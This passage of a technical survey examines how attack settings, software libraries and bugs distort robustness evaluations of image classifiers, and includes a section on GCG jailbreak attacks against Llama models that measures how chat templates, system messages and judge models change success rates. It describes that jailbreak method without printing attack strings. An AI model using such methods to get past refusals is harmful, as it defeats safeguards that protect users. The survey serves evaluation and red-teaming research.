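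| Training method | 10 steps of 2, one run | 400 steps of 4, one run | 400 steps of 4, 100 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 2.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Logit squeezing | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 23.6% | 11.7% | 10.7% |
| Adversarial training | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% |

Under the default attack, the network trained with logit squeezing had the highest robust accuracy of the eight networks. Under the strongest attack, it fell below every network that used adversarial training, adversarial logit pairing or both. It went from 11 points above adversarial training to 5 points below, and both differences exceed the sampling error.

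Most of this drop came from changing the attack from 10 steps of 2 to 400 steps of 4, which lowered the logit-squeezing network's robust accuracy by 20 points. Adding restarts lowered it by another 5.3. The adversarially trained network also lost more than half its robust accuracy between the first two columns, so the short default attack had overestimated that network's robustness too.

The ranking changed again on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs. The attack had to produce a specific wrong label, chosen at random. A network that Kannan and colleagues had released had the best score in the main comparison, 31.8% under the default attack, but scored only 3.6% when the attack used 400 steps and 100 restarts. The stronger attack lowered an adversarially trained network's score from 25.5% to 16.3%.

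The result also depended on which wrong label the attack aimed for. When the attack instead aimed for the label that the classifier ranked least likely, the same adversarially trained network kept 21.8% accuracy under the strongest settings. That label is harder to reach, so the higher accuracy does not mean that the search was worse.

### When more steps only repeat old ones

PGD with a fixed step size computes each point from the previous one alone, so if it returns to a point it has already visited, it repeats the same loop forever. For example, if the loss is highest when a pixel has moved by 3 levels and the step size is 2, a pixel that has moved by 2 goes up to 4, then back to 2, and never reaches 3.

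In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 classifiers from RobustBench, a public collection and ranking of robust image classifiers, with up to 1,000 steps of size ε/4. A version of the attack that stopped whenever a perturbation repeated gave the same robust accuracy as the full attack on every classifier.

For eight of the classifiers, the attack on a surviving image stopped after an average of 35 to 98 steps, so raising the limit from 100 to 1,000 would have made almost no difference. For two CIFAR-100 classifiers, most attacks on surviving images ran the full 1,000 steps without entering a loop. Even for these two, halving the limit to 500 raised robust accuracy by less than 0.1 points.

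Restarts made little difference either. Doldo and colleagues restarted the attack from a new random point after each loop, within a total of 500 steps per image. This changed robust accuracy by at most 0.34 points on seven CIFAR classifiers. Mosbach and colleagues found a 34-point change for the logit-squeezing network, but they spent far more computation on restarts, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Still, 100 restarts lowered the robust accuracy of their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network by only 0.9 points.

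Doldo and colleagues found that fixed-step PGD beat Croce and Hein's adaptive version by 7 to 11 points on four of these seven classifiers, whereas Croce and Hein had found the adaptive version stronger. The comparison changes the step-size rule, the momentum and the starting points together, so it does not show which of them caused the gap.

### Tuning an attack for each robust classifier

A classifier with masked gradients is an extreme case. *HO-FMN* (Mura, Floris et al., 2024) measured the effect of settings on 12 RobustBench classifiers that earlier tests had found fairly robust, nine for CIFAR-10 and three for ImageNet. The attack looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. It lowers its limit on perturbation size after each success and raises it after each failure, so one run estimates robust accuracy at every ε.

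They treated three parts of the attack as interchangeable:

- the loss
- the optimiser, which turns gradients into steps
- the schedule that shrinks the step size over time

This gave 12 combinations. For each combination and classifier, they tried 32 sets of values for the remaining settings, such as the initial step size and the momentum. They spread the first eight sets across the permitted ranges and used a statistical model of the earlier results to choose the other 24. The best set was the one with the smallest median perturbation.

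The top-ranked combination lowered robust accuracy on all 12 classifiers, by 1.9 to 3.9 points compared with the attack's original settings. The largest drop was from 63.5% to 59.6%, on a small CIFAR-10 network. Each result comes from 1,000 images, so a single drop of this size could be partly chance, but it is hard to explain drops on all 12 classifiers by chance. Mura and colleagues tuned the attack on separate images, so the drops do not come from fitting it to the test set.

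The extra computation was for tuning. Tuning one combination on a batch of 128 images took about 263 seconds, while one attack on a batch of that size took about 7.5 seconds. Once tuned, the attack needs only one run per image. Some of the selected step sizes were at the edge of the range that Mura and colleagues searched, so a wider search might find even stronger settings.

They also ran Croce and Hein's adaptive PGD with two losses, which isolates the effect of the loss. On one CIFAR-10 classifier, robust accuracy was 65.1% with cross-entropy and 61.6% with the scale-independent loss. The scale-independent loss was stronger on seven of the 12 classifiers, all for CIFAR-10. Cross-entropy was stronger on the other five, including all three ImageNet classifiers. A tester who used only one of these losses would have overestimated the robustness of some classifiers more than others.

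The optimiser can matter too. In *Model-Agnostic Meta-Attack*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2021) replaced PGD's rule for choosing steps with a small neural network that learns to propose them, and reported consistent gains over hand-designed rules. They then added a different method for choosing starting points. With both changes, all 12 defences they tested had lower robust accuracy than under AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's fixed set of four attacks. AutoAttack had therefore overestimated the robustness of all 12, but this comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the learned steps and how much from the new starting points.

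### Attacks assembled from interchangeable parts

Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues extended this approach from a dozen combinations to 576 in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*. They combined four losses, three ways of weighting the input features, three distance measures and four optimisers. Each attack could also use a random starting point, a change of variables that keeps pixel values valid, both or neither. Only eight of the resulting attacks were already known.

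In one study, researchers ran attacks for 1,000 steps on seven datasets of images, phishing websites, network traffic and malware. For each dataset, they attacked one classifier with adversarial training and one without. They plotted the classifier's accuracy against the budget each attack used, and recorded the lowest accuracy that any attack reached at each budget. Attacks whose curves stayed closer to this minimum ranked higher. No single attack was best at every budget.

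Changing an attack's parts could change its strength several times over. On handwritten digits, 192 of the attacks were designed for a limit on the largest pixel change. The strongest of these needed a limit of 0.22, on a scale from 0 to 1, to bring accuracy below 1%. PGD needed 0.29, and the weakest attack that succeeded needed 0.97. Another 57 never reduced accuracy that far.

Rankings from one setting often did not hold in another. Sheatsley and colleagues compared them by rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and near 0 for unrelated ones. When the limit was on the largest change to any pixel, the ranking for digits carried over almost perfectly to Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in the same format. The ranking for CIFAR-10 did not carry over to any other dataset.

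Adversarial training could even reverse the ranking of attacks. On digits, with perturbations measured by Euclidean length, the ten best attacks on the ordinary network had a median rank of 445 out of 576 on the adversarially trained one. Ten attacks picked at random would have had a median rank of about 288, so picking attacks by their performance on the ordinary network was worse than picking them at random.

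Sheatsley and colleagues then tested 1,690 statements of the form "this part is better than that one under this condition". About nine in ten passed a strict test of statistical significance, but many of the differences were modest. A random starting point, for example, was the better choice in only 51 of the 83 significant comparisons that involved it. Significance is easy to reach when each test pools many pairs of attacks, and one loss passed even though it did better in only 61% of its pairs.

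Sheatsley and colleagues disagree with Mura and colleagues about which loss makes attacks stronger, and neither result supports using one loss for every classifier. Sheatsley and colleagues found that cross-entropy beat the scale-independent loss in 96% of pairs for the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, whereas Mura and colleagues found the scale-independent loss stronger on seven of nine CIFAR-10 classifiers. Sheatsley and colleagues suggest that cross-entropy did well because the network had been trained with the same loss. The studies also used different measures. Mura and colleagues compared one adaptive attack at a single ε, while Sheatsley and colleagues averaged over budgets and over many attacks, including weak ones.

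### Recent checks and current practice

Testers still make simple mistakes with step size. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) re-examined their earlier odd finding that PGD was weaker than the one-step attack on classifiers of security data. They kept PGD at ten steps and varied only the step size. Budgets ranged from 0 to 0.30 standard deviations of each input feature, and the last column gives a network traffic classifier's accuracy averaged over that range.

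| Step size | Furthest possible move in ten steps | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.05 | 77.6% |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 76.1% |
| 0.02 | 0.20 | 72.4% |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 67.9% |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | 67.4% |

The one-step attack gave 71.3%. PGD beat it only when ten steps could cover the full budget, and doubling the step size after that made almost no difference. PGD had been weaker because its steps could not move the input far enough, which was not the problem in the logit-squeezing experiment. Rajhans and Khawarev blame clipping at small budgets, but they treat ten steps of 0.01 as adding up to 0.30. The steps add up to only 0.10, so the attack left most of the larger budgets unused.

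Other recent checks found smaller effects. *MemLoss* (2025) reports that more steps or restarts only slightly lowered the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier, and infers that the attack was near its full strength. This is reasonable evidence against severe masking, though a few restarts can still miss adversarial examples that the attack rarely finds.

*Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared two kinds of image network. Using three random starts per image raised the attack success rate on both but did not change which was more vulnerable. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026), the rankings of image models after 200 and 500 attack steps had a correlation of 0.996. These results give more support to the comparisons between models than to the robust accuracies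 themselves, because every accuracy can fall while the order stays the same.

In an experiment on detectors of AI-generated images, *RAID* (2025) varied the attack's step size and number of steps, with three random starts each. It averaged the results over the starts instead of keeping the best one, so they describe a typical run. Even with this averaging, the attack reduced the detectors' AUC by 64.8% to 86.8% of its original value, while Gaussian noise with the same largest pixel change reduced it by only 9.8% to 15.9%.

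These experiments don't show how often poor settings distort published results, because the researchers didn't choose classifiers at random from published evaluations. Mosbach et al. investigated methods whose claims they doubted, which favours large effects. Mura et al. and Doldo et al. took classifiers from RobustBench, which favours small effects because RobustBench already tests its entries with AutoAttack and so tends to exclude those with badly masked gradients. Averaging the 66-point drop with the 2-to-4-point drops would therefore not estimate a typical error.

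Some 2026 papers still use short attacks. *The Shape of Events* (2026) uses ten steps of ε/4 from one random start. These steps can move any pixel across its permitted range, but the search runs only once. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) saves computation by testing a quarter of the CIFAR images, cutting the steps from 100 to 40 and leaving out one of AutoAttack's attacks. With 2,500 images, the sampling error is about 2 percentage points either way when accuracy is 50%.

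*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* defends the shorter attack by arguing that vulnerable images usually fail within a few steps and by pointing out that every model faced the same settings. Doldo and colleagues' figures support the first point, since half of the successful attacks on each of their classifiers needed no more than three steps, although they note that some images need thousands. Using the same settings makes the comparison consistent but not necessarily fair. Mosbach and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks also faced identical settings, for example, and the default attack ranked logit squeezing first.

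## The same attack in different software

In the experiments so far, the researchers varied the settings deliberately. A tester who runs an attack from a software library often chooses only the attack and ε, and leaves the number of steps and restarts, the loss and the code to the library's developers. Two testers using different libraries can therefore report the same attack, classifier and ε but run different searches.

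The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) warned that a model may do well on a test because it is robust or because the implementation of the attack is weak. *Foolbox* (2017), which introduced another library, noted that implementations of the same attack often differ in many details and are not directly comparable. Both libraries offered reference implementations to address this. As more libraries did the same, testers had more versions of each attack to choose from.

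### How AttackBench compares implementations

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six libraries and from the inventors' own code. It mostly kept the default settings but adjusted the number of steps where necessary to fit a limit on computation.

The targets were nine image classifiers, five for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet. One classifier in each group had no defence, and most of the others had adversarial training. Cinà and colleagues used all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 5,000 ImageNet images, so sampling error is small. They ran only 35 of the implementations on ImageNet, after dropping some that had done poorly on CIFAR-10.

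AttackBench limited each implementation to 2,000 passes through the classifier per image. An ordinary PGD step uses one forward pass to compute the class scores and one backward pass to compute the gradient, so the limit allows 1,000 steps. Once an attack reached the limit, AttackBench returned only correct predictions and zero gradients, which stopped further progress. It also saved the best adversarial image found, even if the attack's own code discarded it.

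Cinà and colleagues ranked the attacks separately for four measures of perturbation size. The ℓ0 norm counts the changed pixel values, ℓ1 adds up the sizes of the changes, ℓ2 is their Euclidean length and ℓ∞ is the largest single change. For each image, they sought the smallest perturbation each attack could find. Attacks such as PGD need a fixed ε, so they ran these at ten values of ε per image. They doubled ε after a failure and halved it after a success, then narrowed the gap between the failing and successful values.

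They scored each attack by its *optimality*. Let ρ be the classifier's accuracy on unaltered images and A the area under the curve of robust accuracy against ε. Let A* be the same area for the best result of all, which takes the smallest perturbation that any implementation found for each image. Both areas run from zero to ε₀, the smallest budget at which the best result breaks every image. Optimality is then

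(ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*)

An attack scores 100% if it matches the best result on every image, and 0% if it never succeeds within ε₀. The published scores are averages over the classifiers.

For example, suppose a classifier labels four images correctly and the smallest known perturbations have sizes 1, 2, 3 and 6. Then ε₀ is 6 and A* is 3, the average of the four sizes. An attack that always needs twice the minimum finds sizes 2, 4, 6 and 12. The last counts as 6 because the curve stops at ε₀, so A is 4.5 and optimality is (6 − 4.5)/(6 − 3), or 50%. At ε = 2, robust accuracy is 75% under this attack and 50% under the best one. At ε = 12, it is zero under both. An optimality of 50% therefore does not determine the robust accuracy or the size of the error in it.

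The score also depends on the hardest image. If a fifth image needs a perturbation of size 30, the same attack's optimality rises from 50% to 89%, although it still needs twice the minimum perturbation on every image. Because A* comes from the attacks that Cinà and colleagues tested, a score of 100% would not prove that an attack finds the true worst case.

### Five restarts under a fixed limit

One of the largest gaps between two implementations of the same attack was for APGD, Croce and Hein's adaptive version of PGD. On CIFAR-10 under the ℓ1 norm, the original code scored 90.9%, while the ART library's version scored about 26%. ART's version still fooled the classifiers on 98.8% of images when the perturbation could be of any size, but its perturbations were usually much larger than necessary.

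Cinà and colleagues inspected the code and found that ART runs APGD from five starting points by default, while the original uses one. Extra restarts could only strengthen the attack in Mosbach and colleagues' experiments, which did not limit passes in this way. AttackBench does limit them, so restarts at one value of ε leave fewer passes for trying smaller values. If ten runs share 2,000 passes, each gets 200, enough for 100 steps. Five starts of that length would take 1,000 passes, so the attack could try only two values of ε.

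This explanation is plausible, but Cinà and colleagues report no run of ART's version with a single start, and some of their other figures suggest that restarts are not the whole cause. ART's version averaged 1,176 passes per image, well below the limit and fewer than the original's 1,530, though the limit may still have stopped it on some images. The gap was much smaller under the ℓ∞ norm, where ART's version scored 77.5% and the original 97.5%. The ℓ1 comparison may also involve two different algorithms, because the tables list the original as APGD-ℓ1, a variant that Croce and Hein designed for this norm, and ART's version as APGD.

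The limit had a clearer effect on EAD, another attack that Cinà and colleagues tested under the ℓ1 norm. Foolbox's version averaged 923 forward and 923 backward passes per image and scored 70%. ART's version averaged 334 forward and 1,665 backward passes, for a total of 1,999, so it reached the limit on practically every image. It scored 53.3% and fooled the classifiers on only 85.2% of images at any perturbation size, compared with 100% for Foolbox's version. With a higher limit, the two might have done equally well.

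Low optimality in AttackBench therefore does not show that a library would overestimate robustness in ordinary use. If a tester runs ART's APGD at a single ε with no limit on passes, using its five starts takes more computing time than using one, but may give a lower robust accuracy. In a 2025 summary of the benchmark, Cinà and colleagues warn that seemingly minor differences between implementations can dramatically alter how robust a model appears. The warning is reasonable, but AttackBench supports it only indirectly, because it scores attacks by the size of their perturbations under a fixed limit on passes.

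### Different losses under one name

On ImageNet, two versions of APGD differed by almost 60 points.

| Norm | APGD in AdvLib | APGD in the original code |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 95.9% | 36.2% |
| ℓ∞ | 97.0% | 39.1% |

Cinà and colleagues observed that the original code used cross-entropy, while AdvLib, another attack library, defaults to Croce and Hein's scale-independent loss. They do not report testing both versions with the same loss, so the loss is a possible but unconfirmed cause.

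The difference in loss may not explain the whole gap. The two versions scored about the same on CIFAR-10 under both norms, and cross-entropy was the stronger loss on the three ImageNet classifiers that Mura and colleagues attacked, the opposite of what this explanation requires. A single unusual classifier can't be responsible either, because if the average over four classifiers is 39.1%, at most one of them scored above 79%. Some other difference in the code may have contributed, perhaps one that matters only for larger images or certain classifiers.

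The torchattacks library has different defaults. Its source code sets APGD to ten steps from one starting point, with cross-entropy loss. If a paper reports only "APGD with default settings", the attack could therefore have used one start or five, and either of two losses.

### Faults that produce no error message

Cinà and colleagues also found code that crashed, such as an attack in one library that stops when an image has a certain label. Because testers will notice a crash, it is less likely to mislead them than a bug that lets the code run normally and return a believable but wrong number.

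One such fault is returning the last image instead of an earlier successful one. Pintor and colleagues found it in the PGD code of four widely used libraries: Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks. AutoAttack had a related fault and returned the original image when it found no adversarial example. This can spoil a test that passes the output to another classifier.

Pintor and colleagues repeated published tests on 100 images per defence to see how often PGD found an adversarial example but failed to return it. One defence, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the largest outputs of each network layer, so the loss can jump between almost identical images. Robust accuracy under PGD was 67%. On 23% of the images, however, PGD had found an adversarial example during its search but returned a later image that the classifier got right. If that share refers to all 100 images, returning the best image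 would have lowered robust accuracy to 44% without extra computation.

Pintor and colleagues made this correction, increased the number of steps, and averaged the loss over 2,000 random points near the image. Together, the three changes lowered robust accuracy to 9%, but the paper does not report the effect of the correction alone.

A second defence applies a random transformation to each image before classifying it. PGD left its robust accuracy at 32%. For 33% of images, PGD found an altered version that fooled the classifier but discarded that version. The second figure can exceed the first because the transformation changes with every evaluation, so a version that fools the classifier once may not fool it again, even if PGD returns it. After the same three kinds of correction, robust accuracy was zero.

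PGD converged smoothly on an undefended network and an adversarially trained one, and discarded no successful adversarial examples. A developer who tested the library only on classifiers like these would not notice the fault.

Another fault is leaving the sign function out of the PGD formula, so that each pixel moves by the step size times the gradient. If the step size is 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the gradient at a pixel is 0.00001, ordinary PGD moves the pixel by almost eight brightness levels, while the altered version moves it by 0.0000003. Fifty such steps add up to 0.000015, less than a hundredth of one brightness level.

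Pintor and colleagues found this omission in the tests of two defences. One detects attacks by checking how stable the classifier's decision is near an image. Its robust accuracy fell from 77% to 1% when they restored gradient normalisation and increased the number of steps from 50 to 100. The other, Deep Neural Rejection, which Pintor's co-author Angelo Sotgiu had proposed, adds a class for suspicious images. Its robust accuracy fell from 75% to 3% when they increased the number of steps and changed the loss so that the attack no longer got trapped in the extra class.

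The table gives robust accuracy for six of the seven defences they re-examined. It leaves out one that compresses images as JPEGs.

| Defence | Original test | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, scale-independent loss | Corrected attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Diverse ensemble | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
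| Stability detector | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| Deep Neural Rejection | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

The two APGD columns compare the losses much more directly than the ImageNet results in AttackBench. Defensive distillation makes the classifier so confident that cross-entropy gradients vanish, and switching from cross-entropy to the other loss lowered its robust accuracy from 99% to zero. The same switch raised the stability detector's robust accuracy from 3% to 68%. A library's default loss can therefore make either defence look strong.

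The number of steps changed the result for the diverse ensemble, a group of networks trained to differ from one another. The original test used ten steps of PGD. When Pintor and colleagues increased the number to 100, robust accuracy fell from 48% to zero. APGD also reduced it to zero with either loss function.

All these drops are much larger than the sampling error for 100 images. But they do not show how common such faults are, because Pintor and colleagues mostly chose defences whose original tests other researchers had already discredited.

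Testing an attack without a limit on perturbation size can reveal faults in its software as well as in its search. In AttackBench, Foolbox's version of the BB attack fooled the CIFAR-10 classifiers on only 38% to 43% of images, depending on the norm, even without a limit.

However, failing this check does not always mean that the code is wrong. Pintor and colleagues also applied it to APGD on six newer defences, using ten images for each. The unlimited attack failed on two to five images for five of the defences, and on all ten for the sixth. They call all six evaluations unreliable. The result is a good reason to try an attack designed for each defence, but it does not show how far robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 would fall.

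### One attack on a language model

Software can change the result in more places with language models, because it also assembles the text the model receives. In *Position*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on GCG, an automated attack that searches for wording that makes a model comply with a request it should refuse.

The tests used GCG to attack Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the first 100 prompts from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. A second language model judged the answers. An attempt counted as a success if any candidate that GCG tried during its 250 steps led to a harmful answer. The first row below is the reference setup, and each other row changes one thing.

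| Setup | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Meta's chat template, strict filter, 16-bit weights | 77% |
| Hugging Face's chat template | 85% |
| Filter from nanoGCG, a widely used implementation | 78% |
| Filter that allows characters outside the basic English set | 73% |
| 8-bit weights | 71% |
| No system message | 47% |

A chat template is the fixed format that separates the user's text from the model's. A system message contains the developer's general instructions. The filter rejects unsuitable candidates, including those that no user could enter as ordinary text. Eight-bit weights store the model's parameters less precisely to save memory.

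Only the filters are part of the attack. The template, system message and weight precision change the system under attack, even though the model might be listed as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in a paper in every case.

Beyer and colleagues then tested the effect of a single coding error on an older model, Llama-2-7B. This model starts every reply with a whitespace token, a unit of text that disappears when software converts the reply into readable characters. The attack succeeded 91% of the time when its code accounted for this token, but 63% when it did not, because part of the search then went toward a mismatch unrelated to the request. A tester using the faulty code would have overestimated the model's robustness and seen no sign of the error in the readable output.

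### Which of these gaps exceed sampling error

Both experiments used 100 prompts, so a single success rate near 75% has a sampling error of about 8.5 points either way. To compare two rates, Beyer and colleagues use a z-test elsewhere in their paper. It divides the gap by its standard error,

√( 2p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the average of the two rates and n the number of prompts in each test. Applied to their GCG results, it gives the following values. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two setups had the same true success rate.

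| Comparison | Gap | z | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit and 8-bit weights (77% and 71%) | 6 points | 0.97 | 0.33 |
| Meta's and Hugging Face's templates (77% and 85%) | 8 points | 1.44 | 0.15 |
| Lowest and highest with a system message (71% and 85%) | 14 points | 2.39 | 0.017 |
| With and without a system message (77% and 47%) | 30 points | 4.37 | 0.00001 |
| Llama-2 with and without the coding error (63% and 91%) | 28 points | 4.70 | 0.000003 |

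The system message and the whitespace token clearly made a difference. The evidence that the other changes mattered is weaker than Beyer and colleagues suggest when they write that success "varies significantly between 71% and 85%". The setups that produced those two results differ in both template and precision. They are also the lowest and highest of five setups, and the largest of the ten gaps between pairs of setups will often look significant by chance. A chi-squared test of all five setups together gives a p-value of about 0.16, so a single true success rate could have produced all five results.

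Every setup used the same 100 prompts, so comparing results prompt by prompt might detect smaller effects. If all 77 prompts that succeeded with Meta's template also succeeded with Hugging Face's, the eight additional successes would have a p-value of 0.008. But Beyer and colleagues report only the totals. They also give only one result per setup, so the table doesn't show how much the results would change if GCG ran again with different random choices.

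Beyer and colleagues do not regard testing without a system message as reasonable. They included that setup to show why testers should follow the model developer's instructions. The 30-point gap therefore shows how much a tester's omission can change the result, while the 71% to 85% range covers setups that a careful researcher might choose.

### When the judge is also software

Results also depend on the judge, the program that decides whether an attack succeeded. Beyer and colleagues ran ten attacks on 25 language models and had two common judge models assess the same 5.3 million answers. One judge gave lower success rates throughout, as they expected from its stricter definition of success. The difference varied across attacks and models, reaching 25% for some attacks and 24% for some models, enough to change which model looks safer. Beyer and colleagues did not have people label the answers,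 so the comparison does not show which judge was more accurate.

Beyer and colleagues found human ratings for a published comparison of two models from 2024, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 313 harmful requests. According to the automated judge, o1 refused correctly 87.5% of the time and Claude 78.9%, figures that Beyer and colleagues estimated from a published graph. The p-value for this gap is about 0.004. The human ratings were 92% and 90%, with a p-value of about 0.38. The automated judge had underestimated Claude's rate by 11.1 points and o1's by 4.5, and this difference accounts for most of o1's apparent lead.

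## Published defences tested again

In many published re-tests, one team reports a defence's robust accuracy and another team checks whether the figure holds under a changed attack. A re-test can show why one figure was wrong, but researchers rarely choose the defences they re-test at random, so the results may not be typical of published defences.

### Four early re-tests

Defensive distillation trains a network on the probabilities that an earlier network produced. Training divides the class scores by a constant T before converting them into probabilities, and at test time T returns to 1. The gaps between scores are then T times as large as in training, so the cross-entropy gradient vanishes. The inventors reported that distillation cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner achieved a 100% success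 rate with a loss based on the class scores instead of the probabilities.

They also changed the optimiser and searched for the smallest successful perturbation instead of fixing ε, so their result does not show the effect of changing the loss alone. That small change was probably enough, since Pintor and colleagues later broke a distilled network by changing only the loss in APGD.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference. All nine had been published with claims of robustness against an attacker with full access to the network, but without a mathematical proof. Seven of them masked gradients. New attacks broke six of these seven completely and one partly, within the attack limits set in the original papers. The code changes were often short, such as substituting a derivative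 or averaging over random draws, but choosing them required understanding each defence.

*Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye, 2018) re-tested an ImageNet classifier that Kannan and colleagues had released, with a claimed robust accuracy of 27.9%. When PGD ran for longer, the accuracy fell to 0.6%. This change to the attack is simple but takes more computation. The result doesn't prove that adversarial logit pairing fails everywhere, since Mosbach and colleagues' network for handwritten digits kept 88.9% accuracy under their strongest attack.

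By 2020, many researchers were designing adaptive attacks to test their own defences. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) nevertheless broke all 13 defences they examined, most of which had originally been tested with such an attack. They built a separate attack for each defence, so these were not small changes to a standard method.

### How AutoAttack works

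Few testers have the expertise to design an attack for every defence. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test that needs no tuning. It runs four attacks with the same settings on every classifier and counts an image as robust only if all four fail.

Two of the four use APGD, a version of PGD that shrinks its step size during the run. Each move combines three quarters of the new step with a quarter of the previous move. In a run of 100 steps, APGD checks the step size after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if the loss rose in fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check, or if neither the step size nor the best loss has changed since then.

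The difference-of-logits-ratio loss, or DLR, is the scale-independent loss from earlier sections:

DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong score) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z_y is the correct class's score, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. If the correct class scores 5 and the next two score 3 and 1, the loss is −2/4, or −0.5. Multiplying every score by 100 does not change the loss.

AutoAttack uses a targeted version of the loss, which pushes the image towards one chosen wrong class t. The numerator becomes z_y − z_t, and the average of the third- and fourth-highest scores replaces z₍₃₎. Without that replacement, the loss would be −1 whenever the correct class ranked first and the target ranked third, and the attack would have no gradient to follow. The original loss needs at least three classes and the targeted version needs at least four, so neither works on a detector that only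 separates AI-generated images from real ones.

The four attacks are:

- APGD with cross-entropy, in one run of 100 steps
- APGD with the targeted DLR loss, in a run of 100 steps for each of nine wrong classes
- FAB, which uses gradients to look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, again for nine wrong classes
- Square Attack, a random search that uses the classifier's scores but no gradients, with 5,000 queries per image

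### How many published figures fell

Croce and Hein first tested 49 classifiers with no random components, taken from recent conference papers. For 48 of them, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 classifiers, and more than 30 points for eight of those. The median drop was 3.9 points across the 46 classifiers in their main table.

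Defences with random components did worse. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each APGD step to reduce the effect of the randomness. All nine results were lower than the published figures, seven of them by more than 10 points.

The results for individual attacks show why AutoAttack needs more than one. The table covers classifiers that Mądry, Wang and Zhang, Pang, Xiao, Taghanaki and their colleagues proposed. The last row is for handwritten digits and the others are for CIFAR-10.

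| Classifier | Published | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| Wang and Zhang | 66.9% | 69.6% | 29.7% | 29.1% | 66.8% | 26.9% |
| Pang | 31.4% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
| Xiao | 52.4% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |
| Taghanaki | 64.3% | 30.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

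If cross-entropy had been the only attack used, Pang's classifier would have looked the most robust of the five, but two other attacks broke it on every image. Square Attack fooled Xiao's classifier on about three quarters of the images it had originally labelled correctly, while FAB fooled it on none. On Mądry's adversarially trained network, the results of the three gradient attacks differed by only half a point.

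AutoAttack replaces the whole attack, so these drops don't measure the effect of one small change. The comparison with the published figures is also imperfect, because some of the original papers tested only part of the test set and Croce and Hein had to retrain some of the classifiers from released code.

Some claims held up when tested again. AutoAttack failed to lower only one figure, 52.81%, which came from a test with 180 restarts of 200 steps each; AutoAttack gave 52.84%. For a classifier of handwritten digits, AutoAttack gave 93.96% and a mathematical proof guarantees at least 93.32%, so the true robust accuracy on those images must lie between the two. Few other published figures have such a lower bound, and Yang and colleagues showed that AutoAttack's results can still be too high.

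### A defence whose inventors checked for masking

In *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019) proposed a replacement for adversarial training that needs less computation. They added random noise to the training images and used either logit squeezing or label smoothing, which moves part of the target probability from the correct class to the others. Without the noise, networks trained with either method had zero robust accuracy on handwritten digits.

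Shafahi and colleagues' main CIFAR-10 example used logit squeezing with noise. Under 20 steps of PGD on the margin loss, with ε = 8/255, the network kept 49.7% accuracy, compared with 46.9% for Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network. Shafahi and colleagues knew that gradient masking could produce such a result, so they ran several checks.

The first change was to add restarts. With 20 steps and cross-entropy, robust accuracy fell from 52.3% with one run to 49.9% with nine, and the last few restarts made almost no difference. This is good evidence that a typical 20-step run came close to the best of nine. It is much weaker evidence against rare successes, because nine failed restarts on an image rule out, at 95% confidence, only a success rate above about 28% per restart.

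More steps had a larger effect. On the margin loss, robust accuracy fell from 49.7% at 20 steps to 42.4% at 100 and 40.9% at 1,000. This drop, which Shafahi and colleagues call slight, is three times their lead over adversarial training. They concede that their network is less robust than the adversarially trained one under such strong attacks, but defend it on other grounds, including its accuracy on unaltered images and its shorter training time. Their tables contain no test that combines 1,000 steps with restarts.

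When they also enlarged the budget, accuracy fell to 14.5% at ε = 50/255 and to zero when any pixel could take any value. This shows that the gradients were of some use, but an attack that succeeds with a huge budget can still miss adversarial examples within a small one.

Finally, they plotted the loss around eight images along two random directions, and the surface did not look convoluted. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so two random directions cover very little of the space an attack searches. Another plot used one adversarial direction and one random one, and the loss changed mainly along the adversarial direction. This is better evidence that the gradients were informative, though it still covers only eight images.

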